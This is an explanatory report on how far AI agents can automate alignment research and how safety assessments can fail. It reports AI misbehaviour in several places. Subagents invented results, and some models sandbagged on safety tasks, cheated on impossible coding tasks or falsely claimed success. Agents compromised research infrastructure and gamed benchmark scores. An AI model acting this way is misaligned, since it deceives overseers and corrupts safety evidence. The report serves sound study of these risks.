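In earlier tests of open-ended research, developers submitted AI-written papers to conferences and workshops for anonymous review. Acceptance is weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. The reviews are also unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

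### The institute's question about personas

One question, from a team that included two researchers at the institute, was whether a language model's persona (its stable pattern of behaviour) can be broken down into traits that researchers can measure and adjust separately by changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training). This matters for safety because a model's persona affects, for example, how readily it hacks its rewards. Prompts are an unreliable way to control a persona, and full retraining is expensive. A third approach, activation steering, changes the model's internal states while it runs, but is flawed, according to the brief.

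The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits were independent and could be combined, and at least one test on a behaviour it had not trained directly.

The team's own answer, *Persona Cartography* (2026), uses five traits from personality psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, the team trained one small change to the weights that strengthens it and one that weakens it. Researchers can then scale these changes and add them together:

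```
new weights = original weights + a × (change for trait 1)
                               + b × (change for trait 2)
```

A negative *a* pushes the first trait the other way. *Persona cartography*, the team's post about the work, reports that weakening neuroticism made Google's Gemma 3 show less frustration with impossible problems. Strengthening agreeableness and conscientiousness together made a Llama model comply with fewer disguised harmful requests, and it refused harmless requests barely more often.

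The second question, from a team including researchers at the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to use something specific to how these models work to design an alarm that goes off when new data make such a model less accurate.

### What the agents received

Each question went to one agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which could start subagents. It had $3,000 for model use, a separate GPU budget, its own virtual computer, full web access and five days, later extended to six. It could check its remaining budget and time at any point. It could get feedback from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a conference referee.

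People intervened three times, without giving the agents any scientific direction. They first added a fix that restarted an agent's session whenever a software fault crashed it. This happened 14 times in one project and five in the other, and the agent lost some context each time. They then added the sixth day, because both agents had handed in drafts that their own reviewer rated "weak reject". Finally, they asked for a more readable rewrite.

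### Competent engineering and two rejected papers

The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The agents' engineering was better than expected. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

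The agents then gave up on good ideas too quickly. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but settled on the first method after five hours. It picked five traits by hand, such as "formal" and "cheerful", and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. This is close to circular, since a model trained on formal text will use more formal words whether or not anything deeper has changed. According to the finished paper, changing the weights worked no better than activation steering when both had the same capacity. David Africa, the institute researcher who wrote the review, did find one result interesting, which was that a model could learn the style of misaligned answers without becoming misaligned more broadly.

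In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no alarm could use the model's internal workings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

The AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of looking for better data or starting again. They also gave too much weight to the one outside tool that recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good the AI reviewers were, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well on two bad papers.

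Both agents spent less than half of their model budget and ignored some of their instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them at NeurIPS. Africa found the persona paper "dense and heavily hedged", and it had no charts in its main text, while the human team's had 15.

### Honest records and premature conclusions

Seven of 11 collaborators predicted that an agent would cherry-pick its results, and four predicted that it would misreport an experiment. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments.

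The agents dropped marketable claims in favour of negative results. The persona agent planned to report that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour, but gave this up when an early test found no effect. It later gave a rival method as much training as its own, and this fairer comparison overturned its main claim. In the other project, results from a second model seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding until the agent found an error in the statistics. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agents, which had instructions to check the subagents' work, caught every case.

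Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that agents in other studies reported their luckiest runs without saying so. One possible reason the agents in this study differed is that they had no numerical test score that a lucky run could raise. Their reviewers read the whole paper, and an unsupported claim could count against it. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The finding is also narrower than it sounds, because an agent can report every experiment honestly and still draw a conclusion the experiments don't support. One example is the claim that no alarm could use the model's internal workings. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) suggests that such overclaiming is more common than inventing results. Across eight models and 100 research tasks, it counted 625 cases of overclaiming and 125 of invented results. The Claude Opus model in the test had 86 cases of overclaiming and three of invented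 results.

Some collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result is itself similar to reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues define reward hacking more narrowly, as winning a high score with an attractive but unsupported claim. The logs contain no sign that the agents were trying to fool anyone, which supports Kirgis and colleagues on the question of intent. But the task required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed, so a negative result was an easy way to finish. In safety research, settling early on a negative result can do as much harm as cherry-picking. A team that reads that no alarm can work may stop looking for one, and a weak test that finds no deception can be falsely reassuring.

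### What two cases can and cannot show

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the test, the collaborators' median estimate was that an agent had a 30% chance of writing an acceptable paper. At that rate, both papers would be rejected 49% of the time.

The logs are more informative than the verdicts because similar faults appeared in both projects and in a rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex. The agent in the rerun found a more realistic dataset, but it too ran undersized experiments and got a negative result. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

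The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they already had their own answers in mind. Africa suggested the agent should have used an established set of traits, such as the five his own team had used. He also remarked in passing that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper, although the brief had not mentioned the aims he named. His objection to the word lists doesn't depend on these preferences. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They have released the full logs for the project whose human-written paper is public.

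Newer models have improved on these results, but no paper in the *Into the Unknown* benchmark from October 2026 fully met the scientist's standard. Four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers and three of Claude Opus 5.5's met at least 90% of the relevant criteria.

*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tested, on a smaller scale, whether models can work out which experiments an alignment claim needs. Models saw a paper's main finding and gave up to 64 proposals for the experiments that had been removed. Between them, they recovered all eight findings removed from one paper but only two of the seven removed from another. Claude Fable 5 did no better than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test covered only four papers, so these results are suggestive at best, and a good research plan can differ from the one the authors followed.

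### Single steps in a messy workspace

Researchers can also give an agent one step of a project at a time, and OpenAI measures its own agents' success on such tasks. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *ARE-bench* from 75 requests that researchers had made to agents in their own projects, such as repairing an experiment or restructuring a paper. They restored each workspace to its state just before the request, without tidying it, so it could contain outdated drafts, failed attempts and misleadingly named files. The agent also received a summary of the earlier requests that still applied, about ten per task.

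An AI judge grades each attempt against a hidden checklist that averages about 16 items. Some items come from the request itself, and others from earlier decisions or from papers and settings in the workspace. The agent succeeds only if it passes every item. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 66.2% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 56.9%, while five other models scored between 25.8% and 39.6%. Of GPT-6.1 Sol's 76 failed attempts, 47 missed only one or two items.

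Lin and colleagues also scored each stage of research separately, counting a task as passed if the agent met every item for that stage:

| Stage | Items per task | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveying literature and defining the problem | 4.3 | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Designing experiments | 6.5 | 73% | 76% | 59% |
| Preparing data and software | 2.3 | 90% | 85% | 86% |
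| Writing code | 6.8 | 85% | 77% | 71% |
| Running and repairing experiments | 5.2 | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Analysing results | 2.7 | 86% | 79% | 71% |
| Writing papers | 8.6 | 81% | 65% | 62% |

Stages with more items per task are stricter, because each item is another chance to fail. This may explain much of the high score for preparing data and software. It can't explain why agents did worse at running experiments than at writing code, because writing code had more items per task. When code fails, the agent usually finds out quickly, whereas an experiment can run smoothly and still not answer the question.

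In one task, a researcher was training a program to match photographs to a three-dimensional scene. Part of its loss, the error that training tries to reduce, was stuck at zero, and the researcher asked for a repair that kept to the method in a particular paper. Two attempts got the training going again. One passed all 20 items, while the other passed 16 because it had changed how the program aligned coordinates, labelled matches and calculated the loss. Anyone who checked only that training had resumed would have accepted both, although Lin and colleagues did not measure whether the changes made the final program less accurate.

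Agents often failed to meet requirements inherited from earlier work. Three models each passed about 69% of tasks when Lin and colleagues checked only the explicit delivery requirements and general professional standards. When they added requirements from the project's history and files, the scores fell to 40.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 31.6% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 28.4% for Kimi K3. Some of this drop would occur with any added requirements, because they make a perfect score harder. But the three models had scored almost the same before, so the new gap between them also reflects a real difference in how well they followed the project's earlier decisions.

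These scores depend on AI judges. Two other judges agreed on 92.8% of 9,874 verdicts. One was consistently stricter, but the ranking of models changed little from judge to judge. Lin and colleagues have not yet compared the judges' verdicts with independent human labels. GPT-6.1 Sol ran in Codex, while the other models ran in Claude Code, so its lead may be partly due to the difference in software.

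The projects come from several fields, so the results may not carry over exactly to alignment work. Agents may also do worse in an ordinary research folder, where nobody has written them a summary of the decisions that still apply.

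## How much agents speed up research: OpenAI's measurements and other evidence

Agents can finish many single tasks without speeding up research much, because people still have to choose the tasks, check the results and decide what to do next. OpenAI has published two reports on how its own agents have changed this work. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers OpenAI's research organisation up to August, and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, continues to October.

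### Running time, spending and experiments

Until June, agents at OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, the organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so a researcher who leaves four agents working for six hours has used three. An agent that spends all day on a wrong approach adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem, so the figure of 3.1 doesn't mean a researcher with agents gets as much done as four people.

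Spending has the same weakness. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. One researcher in ten used more than $7,000 a day in August, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a figure of up to $23,000 from the later report. These figures are based on the list prices an outside customer would pay, and OpenAI's own costs may be quite different. Switching to a more expensive model would also raise the figures, even if the agents did no more work.

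The number of experiments is closer to a measure of research. In August 2026, people at OpenAI who ran experiments averaged more per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing capacity had also grown significantly, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, points out that experiments per researcher had almost levelled off in the November report, although use of coding tools and tokens had grown by about 900% since July. A shortage of graphics processors could explain this, since an agent can write code for more experiments than the hardware can run. Researchers may also be choosing their experiments more carefully, an improvement the count doesn't measure.

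OpenAI also classified its agents' token use by type of work. In January, most tokens went to writing code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and monitoring runs had grown a lot, while high-level planning was still a tiny share. Deciding what to study takes fewer words than writing a program, so token counts understate the agents' role in decisions. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

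The fall in requests for human help is more direct evidence that agents save time. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. If agents had mostly given bad answers, researchers would probably have gone back to asking colleagues. These figures don't measure whether the repaired experiments were worth running, a question a colleague might have raised.

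### How a classifier grades the tasks

The most informative figure is the share of delegated tasks that agents complete without human intervention. OpenAI estimates that from March to October this share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

In the September report, an AI classifier sorted tasks by how long a person would need and looked for evidence of whether each one had succeeded. OpenAI also tracked how often a person intervened. Any of these judgements can be wrong. For example, a researcher may accept a result and find the mistake days later, in another session.

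The September charts also exclude tasks with an uncertain outcome, which can change the success rate considerably. Suppose researchers delegate 1,000 tasks and the classifier labels 700 of them with a clear outcome. If 322 of those succeeded, the reported rate is 322/700, or 46%. If 20% of the other 300 tasks also succeeded, the true rate is 38%, and if 60% of them did, it is 50%. The lower figure may be more realistic, because people sometimes abandon a session that is going badly without saying why.

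OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A researcher who has to monitor several agents saves less time than their running hours suggest.

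### When the mix of tasks changes

Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model for its users.

The overall rate can therefore rise even if agents don't improve at anything. Suppose researchers delegate only these two kinds of task:

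| Share of monitoring tasks | Overall success rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% = 36% |
| 40% | 0.4 × 79% + 0.6 × 25% = 47% |

In this example, success rises by 11 percentage points because people hand over more of the work that agents already do well. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so its figures reflect both better agents and better choices about what to delegate. Learning what to delegate helps a laboratory, but the gains may stop once researchers have handed over all the suitable work.

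Changes in the mix of tasks can also hide progress. The September report describes researchers delegating longer and more high-level tasks as agents improved, and harder tasks lower the success rate. Sorting tasks by length solves only part of this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could separate improvements in agents from changes in the tasks by weighting each kind of task by its share in March, or by giving old and new agents the same fixed set of tasks, such as those in ARE-bench.

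### What people believe and what trials found

In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", output that looks finished but is careless or poor. They said that people had come up with the ideas sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than agents at coming up with ideas.

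OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If 60% of a team with agents does as much as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6), assuming that output is proportional to team size. If computing is the main limit, a team that loses 40% of its people loses less than 40% of its output, so the implied benefit is smaller.

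People can also be wrong about how much AI helps them. The programmer Simon Willison describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

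That trial tested early 2025 tools on developers who knew their code very well, so it is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and in February 2026 published results covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

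METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true benefit was probably larger than measured. METR also had trouble measuring time when developers ran several agents at once.

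A randomized trial is still the best way to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes in a year. Researchers who refuse to work without AI might accept a trial that randomly gives them either the newest agent or last year's. This would measure the benefit of a year's progress in agents, but not the benefit of using agents at all.

### Why the whole project speeds up less

Suppose a safety project takes ten weeks. The team spends six weeks writing code, running experiments and making charts, and four weeks choosing the question, reading transcripts and deciding what the results mean. Agents then do the first part five times faster. Six weeks become 1.2, and the project takes 5.2 weeks, so it is about 1.9 times faster overall. The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is

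```
speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − f) + f/s )
         = 1 / ( 0.4 + 0.6/5 )  ≈  1.9
```

where *f* is the share of the work that becomes faster and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. Even if agents did their part instantly, the other four weeks would remain, and the project could not become more than 2.5 times faster. In the 5.2-week version, those four weeks take up 77% of the time. OpenAI makes the same point about its own research. As automation proceeds, the work that is hardest to automate takes up more of researchers' effort, and computing may also become a tighter limit.

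Checking the agents' work adds to the part of the project that people do. If the team spends an extra week looking for misattributed numbers and lucky seeds, the project takes 6.2 weeks and the speed-up falls to 1.6. If checking takes 4.8 weeks, the agents save no time.

Software development shows a similar pattern. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on software releases. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) puts the increase in releases at 30%. By the formula, speeding up one step tenfold gives a 30% overall gain if that step used to take about a quarter of the total time. However, lines of code are a poor measure of speed, and some releases may have become larger.

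The formula can also underestimate the benefit, because it doesn't account for people changing what they work on or how they do it. When experiments take little effort, a team can try twenty ideas, as Anthropic's agents did, instead of arguing about which two are best. A researcher can also read transcripts from one project while agents run another. This helps most when the results need little interpretation.

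### Estimates for Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Another approach is to measure how quickly a laboratory's models improve. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with unusual access to the company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

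METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

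METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, or to 1.3 times if the overall figure is 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But METR's estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80%.

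Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate comes from an index that weights tasks by the time people would spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. As a rough comparison, if that 26% had taken people no time, the work as a whole would have gone about 1.35 times faster. To reach 1.9, the other 74% would have to go about 1.4 times faster too, which is possible because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead.

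Grendel1209 sees OpenAI's November report as evidence against METR's conclusion. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a similar benefit should appear at OpenAI, yet the number of experiments per researcher there has hardly grown. This doubt is reasonable, but the comparison is indirect, because a lab can make faster progress with the same number of experiments if it chooses them better or makes fewer mistakes running them.

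Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

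At the end of November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. His statement and the October report's can both be true. AI may be doing a lot of useful work while further improvements get harder to find, so that progress stays steady with AI's help but would slow down without it. A laboratory can also release models more often without improving them faster. The October report is better evidence about the pace of improvement because it compared the trend over time, while the interview gave an overall impression.

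### Whether safety research gains as much

None of these figures covers alignment researchers alone. OpenAI's September report counts everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about model capabilities on well-specified tasks, and METR's trials tested open-source programmers. Anthropic's agents beat human baselines on alignment problems within hours or days and at modest cost, but those problems already had a way to score results, and the comparison covered one step of the research.

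The relative speed matters because safety researchers have to deal with whatever models capability researchers produce. Suppose agents can speed up 60% of capability research fivefold, but only 30% of safety research. Capability research as a whole then goes 1.9 times faster and safety research 1.3 times faster. If the two fields had been keeping pace, safety research would fall behind each year by more than half a year's work at the old rate. These percentages are made up, and the measurements above can't be used to work out the real ones.

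The share may be smaller for safety research. More of the work is hard to supervise, and wrongly concluding that a model is safe can be harmful, so people may need to check more. But Cotton-Barratt argues that both kinds of research need similar abilities from an agent. Many alignment experiments also use small models and finish within hours, so a shortage of computing may slow them less.

OpenAI writes that it can't assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace. On the day of the September report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

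### The missing benchmark

Part of the difference between the fields may come from what developers choose to measure. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that laboratories speed up capability research by automating more and more tasks whose outcomes can be graded. Benchmarks for AI research already exist, and some companies sell training tasks for it. Safety research has narrower benchmarks, such as AuditBench for techniques that audit a model's alignment, but no large, popular one. frmsaul proposes building one, provisionally called AISafetyResearchBench.

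Such a benchmark could show researchers which safety tasks they can delegate, and to which model. It would also give laboratories a public ranking to compete on, which would increase the demand for training tasks in safety research. Laboratories already build or buy some of these tasks and measure the results internally, but outsiders can't use private scores to decide what to delegate.

The benchmark could also help detect sandbagging. According to frmsaul, OpenAI recently disclosed that it had caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. If a model did well on capability research but much worse on safety tasks that need the same skills, developers would have reason to investigate whether it was less willing to do safety research. The tasks would need to be closely matched, because a single score can't distinguish unwillingness from weakness.

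One objection is that better safety research can also speed up capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences, began as safety work and helped make chatbots useful. The post argues that capability research already attracts so much talent and money that one more benchmark would make little difference.

A harder problem is that scores reward the work that is already easiest to automate. The post acknowledges that people would still have to choose the metrics, and that some questions are hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. It predicts that automation will free researchers to work on these questions. By the bottleneck formula, they would then spend most of their time on them, and the speed of safety research would depend on how quickly people could answer them. Agents trained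 on the benchmark might also learn to game the score, as agents did in Anthropic's and Arcadia's experiments.

### Where the computing went

Safety research also competes with other work for computing power. OpenAI had to restrict some of its own experiments in 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service that provides isolated training environments. It restored the service with tighter controls, and computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

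OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Until August 6, most of the computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, its most advanced, went to runs that mainly tested safety and security improvements.

On August 7, a second restriction limited researchers to running Astra in more secure environments, because early evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities, the company's category for the most dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline.

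These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in the workloads OpenAI analysed. For every 100 units of computing across those workloads, Astra-class use fell by about 15 units and use by other models rose by about 13. Some of those other runs might have grown anyway, and one week is a short period, but researchers also told OpenAI that they had found other uses for the computing they could no longer use for Astra.

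A restriction on one model may therefore slow work on that model without slowing the laboratory much. It also doesn't automatically give safety researchers more computing. In July, OpenAI used most of the remaining Astra computing to test safeguards. In August, it reported that the computing had moved to other models, but not how it was divided between safety and capability research. A laboratory that wants a pause to help safety research catch up would have to reserve the freed computing for that research.

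## From single results to a judgement that a model is safe

However much computing power safety research gets, someone eventually has to decide from its results whether a model is safe enough to use. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this decision could go catastrophically wrong once agents do most of the research. They consider only agents that are not secretly working against their developers.

In one scenario, people and current agents study how to align the next model, then combine the results into an overall safety assessment, here an estimate of the probability that the model has no hidden goals. If that probability is high enough, the developer puts the model to work, including on research into its successor. With each generation, agents do more of the research, and eventually they write most of the assessment too.

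Failed research is dangerous when the assessment is reassuring, because a developer who knows the research failed can stop. Even a small risk of this adds up over successive generations of models. If each assessment had a 2% chance of wrongly clearing a misaligned model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 18%.

### How errors get through

Alignment researchers have to infer safety from proxies. Capability researchers have benchmarks that measure roughly what they want, but when a model gets an excellent score on an honesty test, alignment researchers still have to judge what the score implies about situations the test didn't cover.

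People are often bad at such judgements, and many people can make the same mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, although they had little evidence for it. They gave the idea up because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Such mistakes are harder to correct in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, correction may come too late, because people might discover that an assessment was over-optimistic only when the model does serious harm.

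The results that go into an assessment also share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next model has no hidden goals. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models acquire their personas, an error in that theory would undermine all of them. A new ability can also undermine many results at once. If a model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable.

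Review doesn't solve the problem, because the errors that remain afterwards are mostly the ones reviewers are worst at catching. Suppose a body of research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the subtle ones. Four obvious errors and 16 subtle ones remain, so the proportion of errors that are subtle rises from 20% to 80%.

### Why agents might make this worse

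Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has all of these faults, but they give five reasons why errors may be harder to find in agents' work.

The most convincing reason to expect an agent's errors to be hard to catch is that developers train models partly on human approval. This training removes the errors people notice, so those that remain are mostly ones that reviewers are likely to miss. Human researchers also want to please reviewers, but they haven't been trained to do so over many thousands of rounds.

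Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model that it is being tested. This example is weaker than it looks, because people probably make this kind of mistake too. AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful requests, had a similar leak in a folder name.

Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share errors. In one small example, nine copies of Claude given no starting suggestions soon settled on the same few ideas. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers may rush. Finally, a method for aligning a future superhuman model might rest on arguments that no person can follow, in which case review could not find errors in them. This last problem has little bearing on today's assessments.

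Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests as evidence that models already make errors on hard work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%. Both models are several releases old, and people can catch most such errors fairly easily.

None of this measures how many errors survive review in agents' work compared with people's. Agents also have some advantages over people, since their experiments can leave complete logs and a team can have a hundred agents repeat an analysis for less than the cost of two hours of a researcher's time. Whether agents make the problem worse therefore depends partly on whether teams use these advantages.

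The risk grows if agents choose the measures as well, because a flaw in a measure would affect all later research that used it.

### Five tests with one possible flaw in common

A simple calculation shows how much shared assumptions matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is misaligned. The team gives it five safety tests. An aligned model always passes, while a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing each test. The new model passes all five. If *m* is the probability that a misaligned model would do so, Bayes' rule gives the remaining risk:

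```
P(misaligned | five passes) = 0.2 × m / (0.2 × m + 0.8)

Independent tests:       m = 0.1⁵                 = 0.00001
                         risk ≈ 0.0000025  (2.5 in a million)

5% chance that one flaw
makes all five miss it:  m = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1⁵   ≈ 0.05
                         risk ≈ 0.012      (1.2%)
```

The possibility of a shared flaw makes the remaining risk about 5,000 times as large, although none of the five results is wrong. The model really did pass every test. More tests of the same kind hardly help:

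| Tests passed | Risk if the tests are independent | Risk with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.025% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.00025% | 1.2% |
| 10 | about 1 in 40 billion | 1.2% |

A different kind of test helps much more. If the model also passes a sixth test that does not share the flaw and misses misalignment 10% of the time, the risk falls from 1.2% to 0.12%. Even a poor sixth test that misses half of all misaligned models would halve the risk, which no number of additional tests of the old kind could do. A team with a thousand agents should therefore have some of them look for different ways to test the model, instead of having them all run variations of the same test.

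The 5% is the weak point of the calculation. If it were 1%, the final risk would be 0.25%, and if it were 20%, the risk would be 4.8%. Researchers have to judge this number themselves because no test result supplies it.

Some connections between papers are easy to see, such as a shared interpretability technique, but researchers miss others if they only compare papers in pairs. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records each result and whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent, but any two together determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that papers in a group can depend on each other in the same way.

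An agent could avoid the problem by picking out a few decisive papers, but the judgement would then depend on whether it picked the right ones. Bowkis and colleagues think forecasting and safety engineering may offer better methods. Engineers sometimes draw a Bayesian network, for example, which is a diagram of which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. The diagram would show the 5% explicitly, so that people could dispute it, though someone would still have to estimate it.

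Training can weaken tests even when they share no flaw. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. If training on similar questions raised each test's miss rate from 10% to 50%, five independent passes would leave a risk of 0.8% instead of 2.5 in a million.

### Starting with work that people can check

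Anthropic responds to such worries by starting with gradable problems, as in its nine-agent experiment and its benchmark-driven post-training system, and later using what agents find there to train them for vaguer work. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this last step. Suppose developers train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent learns to predict a poor measure. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt the approach of splitting a hard judgement into easier questions that people can check, because some of those questions would still need judgement and existing methods have no good way to combine correlated answers.

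Carlsmith's April 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. It distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate them. In the first, people only have to check whether a number went up. In the second, which the essay calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, which explanation fits the data and what to test next. These questions are vaguer, but people have a good record of answering them in biology and physics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to rely on thinking about the question, and their record is much weaker.

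Carlsmith classes much of alignment research as normal science and therefore expects people to be able to evaluate it. Agents could do much of this work early on. Some of it would improve the methods for evaluating everything else, for example by studying how models behave on tasks slightly harder than those they trained on. If people can check answers to physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, harder level, they can train a model on the easiest level and test it on the next, which gives some evidence about how models will do at the level people can't check.

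People can also judge a result partly by how it came about. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is so detailed, and Bob doesn't seem able to invent such a story. The same alibi would be poor evidence from someone who could invent it. Researchers usually have good reason to think a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer. They have less reason to think this about an agent, so they need to check its work more closely.

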